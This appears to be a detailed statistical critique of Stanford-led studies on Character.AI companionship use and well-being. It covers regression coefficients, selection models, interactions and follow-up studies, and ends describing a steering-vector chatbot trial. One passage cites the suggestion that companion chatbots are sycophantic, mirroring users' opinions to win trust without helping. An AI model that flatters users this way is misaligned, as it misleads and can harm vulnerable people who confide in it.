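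The p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.12 for the donors (own calculation), well below the 0.27 for the full sample. Donors therefore seem to differ from non-donors here, and the smaller sample is not enough to explain the difference. The positive link may come largely from people who use chatbots for work. Someone who gets help with a busy job every day could score high on both intensity and life satisfaction, and few donors were productivity users. Another possibility is that non-donors were more inclined to agree with any statement. Both explanations are guesses, but either would make the positive link less interesting than it looks.

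### How large is half a point?

A gap of 0.48 adds up to about three points across the six answers, the same as moving the answer to "I feel lonely" from 3 to 6 and leaving the other five unchanged (own calculation). In the first preprint, the gap for companionship was as large as the gap between single people and people in a relationship, and nearly three times the gap between men and women.

The gap in well-being is modest compared with how much people differ anyway, at about a third of a standard deviation. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random person who named companionship would score lower than a random other participant about 60% of the time (own calculation), compared with 50% if there were no gap. Many people who named companionship therefore have higher well-being than many other participants.

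The intervals, like the intercepts, suggest that this coefficient is in points on the 1-to-7 scale, although the researchers call it standardized. With 1,131 people, a fully standardized coefficient should have an interval of about ±0.06, but the interval for the primary-use measure is almost four times as wide (own calculation).

### Which measure has the strongest link

In the first preprint, the researchers concluded that the association was strongest when people named companionship as their main reason. Stanford University made a similar claim in its news story about intense users with small offline networks. Although 0.48 is larger than 0.32 and 0.27, the raw coefficients don't establish this ranking because their units differ. One unit is the difference between no and yes for the two survey measures, but probably one standard deviation of the companionship share for the chat measure.

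The published intervals suggest that the researchers almost certainly standardized the chat measure before entering it. A share between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so using the unstandardized share for 237 people would have given an interval of at least ±0.33, unless donors' well-being varied far less than everyone else's. The reported interval is about ±0.19 (own calculation).

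Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its measure and dividing by the standard deviation of well-being (about 1.32) puts all three on one scale. For a yes-or-no measure, the standard deviation is the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of people who score 1. For primary use, p is 0.118, so the standard deviation is 0.32.

| Measure | Standard deviation | Fully standardized coefficient | 95% interval |
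|---|---|---|---|
| Primary use | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.06 |
| Description | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.18 to −0.06 |
| Chat | 1 (assumed) | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.07 |

(Own calculation. The last row also assumes that donors' well-being varied as much as everyone's.)

On this scale, the chat measure has the strongest link, rather than the primary-use measure, which now ties with the description measure.

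Full standardization also makes anything rare look unimportant. A disease that affects one person in a thousand may lower a patient's well-being by two points and still have a tiny standardized coefficient, because it explains almost none of the differences within the population. The half-point gap is therefore more useful for judging how companionship users are doing, while the standardized figures are more useful for judging how well each measure predicts well-being. The claim that the association is strongest for primary use holds only for the size of the gap, and even there the intervals for the two survey measures overlap a good deal.

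The chat measure's lead also deserves little weight, because its interval is wide enough to include −0.12. If the true figure among donors were −0.12, a sample this small would give a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time (own calculation), and most of those significant results would overstate the link by chance.

Separately from their own data, Zhang and colleagues also used earlier research on technology and well-being to set the smallest effect they would consider interesting, a coefficient of 0.10 in either direction. Their sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.08. These figures only make sense for fully standardized coefficients, which were −0.12, −0.12 and −0.20. All three are beyond the −0.10 threshold, but their intervals extend to about −0.06 or −0.07. The study therefore shows fairly convincingly that companionship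 users had lower well-being, but it is less certain that the link reaches the researchers' threshold.

### How the selection model works

The first two models include everyone who finished the survey. The third depends on the donors, who differed from the other participants. The researchers tried to correct for this with a selection model that the economist James Heckman published in 1979.

Economists often use such models to study wages. They can only observe wages for people who have jobs, and people who could earn very little may decide not to work, so the average worker is a poor guide to what everyone could earn. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable*, set out Heckman's solution, which uses two equations. With the names changed to fit the Stanford study, they are:

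well-being = α + Xβ + v

donation index = Zγ + e

X stands for the predictors of well-being and Z for the predictors of donation, including a constant. A person donates if their index is above zero. The unmeasured influences are v for well-being and e for donation. The model assumes that v and e follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) and that neither is related to the predictors. The standard deviation is σ for v and 1 for e, and the correlation between them is ρ.

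Everything depends on ρ. If it is zero, whatever else makes people donate has nothing to do with how happy they are, and the donors need no correction. If it is negative, people with a stronger unmeasured inclination to donate also tend to be unhappier. The average well-being of donors with given characteristics is then:

α + Xβ + ρσ × φ(Zγ)/Φ(Zγ)

Here Φ(Zγ) is the predicted chance of donating and φ(Zγ) is the height of the bell curve at Zγ. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, equals the average of e among donors with those characteristics, so it measures how unusual someone had to be to end up in the sample.

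The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives the donation equation:

donation index = −0.52 + 0.07 × tenure − 0.11 × male + 0.45 × non-binary − 0.01 × age + 0.32 × single

If the researchers scaled tenure so that the average is zero, a single woman of 25 with average tenure has an index of −0.52 − 0.25 + 0.32 = −0.45. Under the normal distribution, this index corresponds to a 33% chance of donating and a Mills ratio of 1.10. A woman of the same age and tenure who is in a relationship has an index of −0.77, a 22% chance and a ratio of 1.34 (own calculation from the rounded coefficients).

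The second woman was less likely to donate, so if she did, she probably had a stronger unmeasured reason, perhaps a greater need for the $20. If ρσ were −0.5, single women of 25 who donated would be 0.55 points less happy than single women of 25 in general, and donors in relationships would be 0.67 points less happy than their own group. If single women were truly 0.47 points below women in relationships, the gap among donors would be only 0.35 (own calculation). The model is meant to estimate ρσ from the data and correct such distortions.

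Researchers commonly fit the model in one of two ways. In the two-step method, they first estimate the donation equation, then calculate each donor's Mills ratio and add it to the well-being regression as another predictor. They can also estimate both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

### Why the correction can't do much here

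Estimating ρσ requires distinguishing the Mills ratio from the other predictors of well-being, which is easiest when some variable affects donation but not well-being. *Assessing response bias from missing quality of life data*, which applied Heckman's method to patients who did not return a health questionnaire, recommends including at least one such variable in the selection equation, but the Stanford study has none.

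The degrees of freedom for the chat model equal the 1,131 participants minus 16 estimated quantities: eight coefficients in the well-being equation, six in the donation equation, and σ and ρ. The eight well-being coefficients must therefore be those for companionship, intensity and all five predictors of donation, plus the intercept (own calculation). The table in the first preprint lists exactly these.

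A model like this can still produce an answer, because the Mills ratio is a curve and the other terms are straight lines. But Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter (2026), in *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, note that the curve is close to a straight line over a wide range. The published coefficients make it possible to see how close it is for Character.AI users:

| Invented donor | Index | Chance of donating | Mills ratio | Value on a straight line |
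|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single non-binary person, 20 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Single woman, 25 | −0.45 | 33% | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Woman in a relationship, 25 | −0.77 | 22% | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Man in a relationship, 60 | −1.23 | 11% | 1.71 | 1.71 |

(Own calculation, with average tenure throughout. The straight line joins the first and last rows.)

These four cover most of the sample, and the curve is never more than about 0.03 or 0.04 from the line. A regression that includes age, gender, relationship status and tenure can already reproduce the line, so the model can estimate the correction only from the curve's small bend. The shape of that bend comes from the assumption of a normal distribution. Well-being scores don't fit that assumption perfectly, because nobody can score above 7, while a normal distribution with the sample's average and spread would put about 5% of people above that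 score (own calculation).

The chat model in the first preprint gave an imprecise intercept of 3.83, with a p-value between .01 and .05. That implies a 95% confidence interval of at least 0.9 to 6.7 (own calculation), which is nearly the whole scale. The smaller number of donors can explain only a fraction of this width. The model apparently couldn't show whether donors had low scores because people like them are unhappy or because unhappy people donate. A related model that added willingness to disclose didn't converge, meaning that the software did not reach a stable solution. The researchers suspected that they had too little data to estimate the correlation between donation and well-being.

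The companionship coefficient is less sensitive to the correction than the intercept is, because the chat measure isn't in the donation equation. Two donors of the same age, gender, relationship status and tenure have the same Mills ratio, even if one has 5% companionship sessions and the other has 95%. The correction can therefore change the comparison between them only through the bend in the Mills ratio. Even with ρ at its most extreme, that would change well-being by about 0.05 points for any one donor, and the coefficient by less (own calculation). So −0.27 is probably very close to what an ordinary regression on the 237 donors would have given. An unstable correction is unlikely to have produced the result, but having made the correction also adds little reassurance. Reporting the ordinary regression next to the corrected one would have shown this.

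### What the donation equation leaves out

When the researchers compared donors with non-donors, intensity, willingness to disclose and well-being all predicted donation, but none of them is in the selection equation for donation. According to the supplement, that equation used "demographic and usage-related variables", but tenure is the only usage variable in it.

It is reasonable to leave well-being out of the donation equation because it is the outcome, and the model is supposed to capture its link with donation through ρ. Omitting intensity is harder to justify, because it predicts donation and, in the full sample, well-being. Its influence then ends up in e, which the model assumes is unrelated to the predictors of well-being. Intensity is one of those predictors, so the assumption fails.

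The scale for willingness to disclose partly reflects shyness, which is probably related to loneliness. Willingness to disclose is therefore unlikely to be the missing variable that affects donation alone, even though it had no statistically significant link with well-being by itself in the first preprint (0.07, p = .07). The researchers could have created a better variable by randomly offering some participants $10 for their chats and others $30. The payment would have affected who donated but not how happy participants were, apart from any small effect of the extra $20.

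A more basic problem is that the selection model is designed for a different kind of missing data. Gorbach and colleagues explain that Heckman's method is for studies where the outcome is missing and the predictors are complete. In the Stanford study, everyone answered the well-being questions, but the chat measure is missing for 894 people. The model treats the non-donors' well-being scores as unknown, although the researchers have all of them.

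Multiple imputation and weighting would both use this information. In multiple imputation, a program fills in plausible chat measures for the non-donors many times, based on their keywords, main use, well-being and other answers, and then combines the results. In weighting, each donor counts in inverse proportion to their chance of donating, so someone with a 10% chance stands for ten people and someone with a 50% chance stands for two. The researchers' logistic regression, which includes intensity, disclosure and well-being, already provides these chances. Neither method would help if donation depended on the chats themselves, for example because people with the most intimate conversations refused. Imputation would also be hard to trust with four fifths of the chat measures missing.

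Gorbach and colleagues tested eight approaches to handling missing data on simulated data in which both the outcome and a predictor could be missing. Each approach was biased in at least one scenario. The one that usually did best required the researcher to guess well how the missing values differed from the observed ones. Gorbach and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions and reporting how much the result changes, which the Stanford researchers could still do.

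The best defence of the researchers' choice is that no standard method would have solved the problem, and they did try to address it. According to Kim and Lee, it is often infeasible to find a variable that affects only selection, and Heckman's model can formally do without one. They propose a newer version that does not assume a normal distribution, and *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) proposes another. Kim and Lee's version needs at least one continuous predictor, such as age, and the chance of donating must depend on the predictors in a more complicated way than through one weighted sum. The Stanford donation equation uses one weighted sum, so the researchers would have had to estimate it differently, and 237 donors may be too few for that.

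The missing chats may have distorted the companionship coefficient less than all this suggests. Suppose heavy companionship users average 4.0 in well-being and light users average 5.0. If unhappier people in both groups are somewhat more likely to donate their chats, the donors might average 3.7 and 4.7. Both averages are too low, but the gap is still one point. It changes only if unhappiness affects donation differently in the two groups. For example, if miserable heavy users were too ashamed to share their chats, so that the heavy users who donated averaged 4.3, the gap would shrink to 0.4. Nobody knows if this happened. According to Gorbach and colleagues, dropping people with missing data also gives unbiased coefficients when the missingness depends on the predictors and not the outcome, so even a strong reluctance to share romantic chats would not by itself bias the coefficient.

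### What the chat logs add

The chat model addresses one fairly serious objection to the survey results. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a bad day may rate their well-being lower and, feeling lonely, also describe a chatbot as their only friend. Their mood would then produce both the low score and the companionship label, even if people who use chatbots for company are no unhappier in general. The donors had written their chats before the survey, some of them years earlier, so their mood that day couldn't have affected what they wrote, though it could have influenced which chats they removed.

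The logs also show what share of a donor's sessions involved companionship, so the model can use the difference between 10% and 60%. The study doesn't give the standard deviation of this share, but if it were 30 percentage points, a donor at 60% would have a predicted well-being score about 0.45 points lower than one at 10%. For Ruth, the invented donor, the share is either 10% or 25%, depending on how GPT-4o labels her smuggler's romance. Under the same assumption, that label would change her predicted score by about 0.14 points (own calculation).

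Such decisions may raise the original objection again in another form if GPT-4o is more likely to label sad conversations as companionship. All three measures had a negative coefficient, which is somewhat reassuring because the survey measures don't depend on chat summaries.

The three models share data, though. The donors are about a fifth of the same sample, and their well-being is measured by the same six answers as in the other two models. If companionship users are more candid about feeling bad, or if the score's statements about relationships put them at a disadvantage, all three models have the same fault. The researchers could learn more from the logs by rerunning the two survey models on the donors alone. If the primary-use and description measures also had stronger links with well-being in that group, the chat model's stronger link would be due to who donated. If they didn't, the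 chats would probably contain something about companionship that the survey questions missed.

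## Whether intensity, disclosure and offline contacts change the association

The gap of about half a point between companionship users and everyone else is an average, so it may be much wider for some people than for others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap varies with how intensively people use chatbots, how willing they are to disclose personal matters to them, and how many people they can confide in offline. For each, they used an interaction term, which gives the change in the companionship coefficient when the other variable rises by one unit (here probably one standard deviation).

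| Companionship use combined with | Primary-use measure | Description measure | Chat measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.31 (p = .014) | 0.01 | −0.13 (p = .14) |
| Willingness to disclose | −0.38 (p = .002) | −0.11 (p = .19) | No estimate |
| Offline network | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.28) | 0.01 | −0.02 |

(The network figures for the description and chat measures come from the first preprint.)

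Only two of the eight estimates are statistically significant. Both use the primary-use measure, which counts about 133 people as companionship users.

### Intensity

The −0.31 means that the gap widens by 0.31 points with each unit of intensity. It widens because, among people who named some other main use, well-being is 0.30 points higher for each extra unit of intensity. Among people who named companionship, well-being is almost the same for intense and casual users, with a slope of 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 (own calculation).

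| Intensity | Other main use | Companionship as main use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below average | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| One unit above average | 0.30 | −0.41 | −0.71 |

(Own calculation, in points of well-being relative to someone with average intensity and another main use. The −0.40 comes from the first preprint.)

The well-being gap between companionship users and other users is about eight times as large at high intensity as at low intensity. Nearly all of the increase comes from the other users, because well-being among companionship users hardly changes with intensity.

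The first preprint reported this result under the heading "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being", but its coefficients give a flat slope for companionship users. With so few of them, the true slope could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.22 (own calculation, treating the two groups' slopes as independent). More accurately, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, except when they mainly wanted company.

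Even that may overstate the role of companionship. If the positive slope comes mostly from people who use chatbots for work, as the donors' results tentatively suggest, the flat slope could be typical of anyone who uses Character.AI for leisure. A regression on only entertainment and companionship users would show whether their slopes differ.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that intensity reflects attachment, pride or dependence more than the amount of use, so its link with well-being depends on what the chatbot does for a person. They point to similar findings about social media, television and gaming, where people's motives often matter more than the time they spend. If pride goes with higher well-being and dependence with lower, the two could cancel out and leave no overall association. The intensity scale can't separate them, because a companionship user who is proud of using chatbots and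 one who feels out of touch without them can get the same score. Testing the seven items separately would be a first step toward telling them apart.

### Willingness to disclose

Among people with another main use, each extra unit of willingness to disclose went with 0.08 more points of well-being. Among those who mainly sought companionship, it went with 0.30 fewer points (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30), with an interval of roughly −0.53 to −0.07 (own calculation, on the same assumption as before).

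One unit is about 1.26 points on the seven-point disclosure scale. Among people who name companionship as their main use, someone whose average rating for the statements about confiding in chatbots is 6.3 has a predicted well-being score 0.30 points lower than someone whose average is 5.1. The gap in predicted well-being between companionship users and others is 0.28 points at average willingness to disclose and 0.66 points at one unit above average. It disappears at a rating of about 4.1 (own calculation, with the 0.28 from the first preprint). Companionship users who don't find chatbots especially easy to confide in may therefore be no unhappier than other users who feel the same way, though few participants were at that end of the scale.

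The researchers found this surprising because confiding in other people is usually associated with closeness and better well-being. They suggest that confiding in a chatbot brings less benefit because the chatbot has no experiences to share in return. It may also respond badly to someone in distress, who could then feel dismissed or discouraged from seeking human help. PhillyVoice gives sycophancy as another possible reason, since a companion that mirrors a user's opinions may win trust without being much help.

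One participant's answer in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* fits this account. When this person felt low and wanted to talk to a chatbot, they would remember it was fictitious and feel lonelier. But another participant wrote that chatbots helped with panic attacks better than people did.

The researchers also acknowledge that low well-being could come first, or that something unmeasured could explain the link. Both are plausible for disclosure. A person whose marriage is falling apart has more reason to want a confidant than someone whose life is going well. High scores on the disclosure scale may also partly reflect shyness. If shy people who come to Character.AI for company are lonelier than shy people who come to write stories, the regression would produce the same interaction even if disclosure had no effect.

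The disclosure result may also overlap with the one for intensity. In the first preprint, the regression for each left out the other. People who are very attached to chatbots are probably also more comfortable confiding in them, so the two interactions could be partly the same pattern measured twice. Including both in one regression would help separate them, although 133 companionship users may be too few to do this well.

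### Why the other measures don't confirm this

The chat logs support neither interaction. There is no estimate for disclosure because the selection model didn't converge, though an ordinary regression on the 237 donors would have given a rough one.

The chat logs are inconclusive about whether intensity changes the association. Their coefficient of −0.13 can't be compared directly with the −0.31 for companionship as a main use, because the two have different units. Companionship as a main use has a standard deviation of 0.32, so −0.31 for a change from no to yes is about −0.10 per standard deviation. The chat measure is probably in standard deviations already, which would make its −0.13 slightly larger. But there were few donors, so if the true interaction among them were −0.10, the study would have had only about a 20% chance of finding it statistically significant (own calculations). Donors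 also scored lower on intensity than non-donors, so the logs may include too few of the most intense users.

The description measure is harder to reconcile with the primary-use results. It covers all 1,131 participants, and its interaction with intensity is practically zero. In the first preprint, the slope of well-being on intensity was 0.28 + 0.01 = 0.29 for people who described chatbots in companionship terms, so more intense use went with higher well-being among them, as it did among the other participants.

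The disclosure interaction was not significant for the description measure, which the researchers suggested could be due to limited sample size or differences in how they had classified companionship. Sample size is an unlikely reason, because both survey measures cover the same people and the description measure divides them almost evenly, which makes its estimate more precise. Its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the primary-use measure (own calculation from the p-values).

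How people were classified is a better explanation. About four in five of the people counted by the description measure had named something else as their main use (own calculation), and some may have typed "friend" only because the question gave it as an example. Perhaps intensity and disclosure only matter for people who come to Character.AI mainly for company. That is a reasonable hypothesis for the next study to test, but the results of this one could also be due to chance.

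The first preprint reported nine interactions, including one between intensity and offline networks, and testing that many raises the risk of a chance finding. A strict Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about .0056. The disclosure interaction meets this threshold (p = .002), but the intensity interaction does not (p = .014) (own calculation). The disclosure interaction is therefore better supported, though it still depends on a single survey question about main use.

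### People with few confidants

People with smaller offline networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main use. The share rose by about three percentage points (coefficient −0.03) for each standard deviation decrease in network size, or about two points on the 2-to-12 scale. For example, if 12% of people with an average network named companionship, about 15% of people two points lower would. In the first preprint, the link was equally large but not statistically significant for the description measure, zero for the chat measure, and almost zero for intensity. People with fewer confidants also felt slightly more comfortable disclosing to chatbots.

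Zhang and colleagues see these results as support for social compensation, since people who lack confidants seem to look for them elsewhere. But single people were about five percentage points less likely to name companionship than people in relationships, which the researchers called surprising. Non-binary participants were 19 points more likely to name it than women, and the researchers suggest that people in marginalised groups may turn to chatbots when they lack support offline. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only about 54 non-binary participants.

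The study does not establish whether companionship use is more strongly associated with lower well-being among isolated people. The estimated interaction between companionship use and network size is 0.07. Taken at face value, this means that companionship use goes with well-being 0.29 points lower for people whose social networks are one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.15 points lower for people whose networks are one standard deviation larger (own calculation from the first preprint, where the gap at an average network size is 0.22). But the interval for the interaction runs from −0.14 to 0.28, so the true pattern could be considerably stronger, absent or reversed.

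The 0.22 is less than half the main result, 0.48. This regression compares people with networks of the same size, so it excludes any part of the gap that arises because companionship users have fewer confidants. It also omits intensity, so it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to networks.

### What "no interaction" means here

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean either that there is no interaction or that the study was too small to detect one. The researchers used two further methods to tell these possibilities apart.

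A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The study's was 6.55 in favour of no interaction, so someone who started out thinking both hypotheses equally likely would end up about 87% confident that there is no interaction (own calculation). The Bayes factor depends on how large an interaction the rival hypothesis predicts, because a hypothesis that predicts huge effects fits the data poorly when the estimate is small. If the rival hypothesis predicted interactions of about the size found for intensity, the Bayes factor would be only about 2.5, which is weak evidence (own calculation, using a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.31).

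The other method was an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide which effects are too small to matter (here, those between −0.10 and 0.10) and then check whether the data rule out larger ones. To pass, the estimate has to be at least about 1.65 standard errors inside both limits.

On the scale of the published table, the test fails. The estimate is 0.07 and its standard error is about 0.107, so for the upper limit:

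t = (0.07 − 0.10) / 0.107 ≈ −0.3

The researchers report −3.15, about ten times as large. Full standardization accounts for the difference. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the primary-use measure (0.32) and dividing by that of well-being (1.32) turns the estimate into 0.017 and the standard error into 0.026, while the limit stays at 0.10:

t = (0.017 − 0.10) / 0.026 ≈ −3.2

(Own calculations.)

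The interaction easily passes this version of the test, but mainly because few people named companionship and full standardization shrinks the coefficients of rare characteristics. On the table's scale, the limits of ±0.10 become about ±0.41 points (own calculation), so the test rules out only very large interactions. If the true value were 0.28, the top of the interval, companionship users with few confidants would be half a point below similar people, while those with many confidants would be no worse off than anyone else. Most people would call that difference important, but it would still count as negligible in this test.

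The two interactions that the researchers emphasise also look small when fully standardized, at about −0.08 for intensity and −0.09 for disclosure (own calculation). Both are smaller in magnitude than the researchers' threshold of 0.10, although their intervals extend past it.

### Intense use among isolated people

The ninth interaction, between intensity and offline network, has the strongest statistical support (coefficient −0.11, p < .001). More intense use was associated with higher well-being both for people with few confidants and for people with many, but the slope was steeper for those with few (about 0.36, compared with 0.14).

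| Predicted well-being | Less intense use | More intense use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few confidants | −0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Many confidants | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

(Own calculation, in points relative to someone who is average on both. "Few", "many", "less" and "more" mean one standard deviation from the average. The network coefficient of 0.51 comes from the first preprint.)

People with few confidants had lower well-being overall. But those who used chatbots intensively had higher well-being than equally isolated people who used them less, as social compensation predicts.

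In the first preprint, the researchers interpreted the same interaction in the other direction. The benefit associated with having confidants is smaller among intense users, so they were concerned that chatbots might undermine what people get from their friends. The coefficient alone can't rule out this substitution hypothesis. They also wrote that intense use can negatively influence well-being for people with larger networks, but the slopes don't support this. The slope is still positive for people with many confidants and would turn negative only above a score of about 10 out of 12 (own calculation).

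The upper limit of the well-being scale could also explain the whole pattern. Scores stop at 7, and people with many confidants tend to score high already, so there is less room for intensity to make a difference among them.

This regression doesn't include companionship, so the intense users in it may be using the chatbot for homework, story writing or romantic roleplay. The pattern counts only against the claim that intense chatbot use and low well-being go together among isolated people. It is not evidence that companionship use helps them.

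### How the claim about isolated users changed

The researchers changed their claim about whether offline contacts matter, although the result stayed the same. In the abstract of the first preprint, they wrote that companionship use went with lower well-being particularly when "users lack strong human support", but in the results section they called the interaction between companionship and network size negligible. In the introduction to a revised preprint, they wrote that the association was stronger among people with smaller networks. In the final version, they reported that network size did not detectably change the association. The interaction coefficient for the primary-use measure was 0.07 in both the first preprint and the final version.

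The original claim may have come from mistaking two separate disadvantages for an interaction. In the first preprint, a network one standard deviation below average was associated with a well-being score 0.49 points lower, and companionship as a main use with a score 0.22 points lower. Someone with both would have a predicted score 0.71 points lower even if the companionship gap were the same for everyone (own calculation). Isolated companionship users did have low scores, but most of that difference was shared by isolated people who didn't mainly use the chatbot for companionship.

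In the regressions, intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being among people with few confidants. Stanford University's August 2026 news story still presented isolated users as especially at risk, saying that intense use among people with smaller networks "was correlated with a poor sense of well-being" and that this link was strongest when companionship was the main motive. Testing the claim about companionship would require a three-way interaction between companionship, intensity and network size, which the regression tables don't contain. Perhaps the writer meant that intense users with few confidants score below average, which is true, but only by about 0.15 points.

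Among the 12% of participants who mainly sought companionship, those more willing to share personal information were more likely to have lower well-being, but there was no clear link across all participants. The news story also reports the finding about companionship seekers without limiting it to that group.

Other outlets repeated these claims. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) says that the chatbots may reinforce loneliness, particularly for people with limited social networks. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, an article about the preprint, says in its subtitle that heavy use of AI companions correlates with lower emotional well-being. In the study's regressions, however, heavier use was associated with higher well-being among most participants and had almost no association with it among those who mainly wanted company.

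## Whether companionship use lowers well-being

Three explanations could account for the lower well-being of companionship users in the August 2026 study: using chatbots for company makes people less happy, unhappy people turn to chatbots for company (reverse causation), or something else leads to both (confounding). For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed a man who had lost his partner and later chose a celebrity chatbot on Character.AI as his girlfriend, partly because it was as positive as she had been. A survey might well find him both unhappy and attached to a chatbot, but his grief could explain both.

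The explanations differ in what should happen over time:

| Explanation | Among people who start out equally happy | Among people who start out with equal companionship use | If researchers assign companionship use at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship use lowers well-being | Companionship users end up less happy | No difference in later use | The companionship group ends up less happy |
| Unhappy people seek companionship | No difference in later well-being | Unhappier people use chatbots more for company later | No difference |
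| Something else drives both | Either result is possible | Either result is possible | No difference |

Following people over time doesn't easily rule out confounding. Someone whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel worst in June, and the data would look as if the chatbot had caused the decline. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot avoids this problem, because the assignment doesn't depend on the state of their marriage.

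More than one explanation can be true at once. A lonely person could turn to a chatbot, see less of their friends as a result, and become lonelier.

### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) is by the same researchers and some new colleagues. They gave 1,182 Character.AI users the same six well-being statements twice, on average 362 days apart, and 439 people answered both times. Most of the 1,182 probably also took part in the August study, since the recruitment rules were the same and the average answers were almost identical. The September study is therefore not an independent replication.

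The researchers predicted well-being at the follow-up from well-being at the start and chatbot use at both times, along with age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. In the table, the direct link is between early use and later well-being, and the indirect link runs from early use through later use to later well-being. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Measure at the start | Direct link | Indirect link | Total (own calculation) |
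|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Companionship as main use | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Companionship in keywords | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Willingness to disclose | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

None of the direct links is statistically significant, but this doesn't rule out harm from early use, because the model holds later use constant. If chatbots harm people who keep using them all year, that harm appears in the indirect link. The total of the direct and indirect links is the better measure of whether companionship use lowers well-being.

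The total for companionship as a main use is about a third of the −0.12 in the August study. This means that people who named companionship scored roughly 0.2 points lower a year later than others who had started out equally happy (own calculation). The paper gives no interval for the totals, but the interval for the direct link runs from −0.09 to 0.03, so the true total could easily be zero or twice the estimate.

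The researchers put more weight on the indirect links, which were significant for every measure except companionship as a main use (p = .10). But later use and later well-being came from the same questionnaire, so a person who became depressed in the tenth month and then began talking to a chatbot every night would strengthen the indirect link, even though the depression came first. When the researchers replaced later use with simulated mixtures of early and late use, the association stayed negative but shrank as early use got more weight. This would be expected if low mood increases current use, but also if only recent use affects well-being.

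The published models don't include a path from earlier well-being to later use, so they don't test for reverse causation. The researchers have the data to add this path and could do so quickly.

These estimates might also be too small, because about half of the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began. If chatbots had made them unhappier during that time, their starting scores already included that decline, and the model captures only later changes.

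### Less time with other people

At the follow-up, the researchers also asked how much time people spent with others in person each day. People who used chatbots more for companionship spent less time with others (−0.14), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.02 between companionship use and well-being through in-person contact. This fits the idea of social displacement, in which time with chatbots replaces time with people.

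Lower in-person contact accounts for 0.02 of the total link of about 0.07 between companionship use and well-being, or 30%, and the shares for intensity and disclosure are almost the same (own calculation). These coefficients don't support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and well-being. The claim may be based on the remaining link no longer being statistically significant, but that link had only fallen from −0.06 to −0.05.

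The direction of causation is uncertain here too. The first survey had no question about time with other people, so the model can't show whether companionship users had cut back or had always seen fewer people. Someone who moves to a new city for work, for example, might lose contact with friends before downloading the app.

### The 63% who didn't come back

Of the 1,182 original participants, 743 did not answer the follow-up, but most of them had not refused. By then, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website. About 478 people were still reachable, and 92% of them answered (own calculation).

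Those who returned still differed from those who didn't. They had been less happy at the start, used chatbots less intensively and were more often single, much like the people who donated chats in the August study. Average well-being was 4.79 among everyone at the start and 4.40 among those who returned a year later (own calculation). Because happier people were more likely to drop out, this difference doesn't mean that well-being fell by 0.4 points.

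The researchers again used a selection model to correct for dropout, this time with a more suitable variable, the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. People who had completed more tasks were much more likely to return, and there is no obvious reason why that number should affect their happiness. But the correction can't recover what happened to people who left for unmeasured reasons, such as a crisis during the year.

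### Testing both directions

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested for reverse causation by surveying adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. At any given time, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

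The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection.

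Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures something more stable, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. That is plausible, but the result for the single question may also have been partly luck, since one question is a noisy measure and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

They also asked about major life events, such as break-ups and relocations, and found that these were not followed by more chatbot use. This is weak evidence against the idea that upheaval in people's lives explains both the chatbot use and the unhappiness, although questions about major events might miss slower problems, such as a long illness.

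### Trials with warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

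The researchers varied how much the chatbot's behaviour encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made the model act warm, personal and interested in the user, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They tested five strengths, from −1 to +1, much like doses in a drug trial. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

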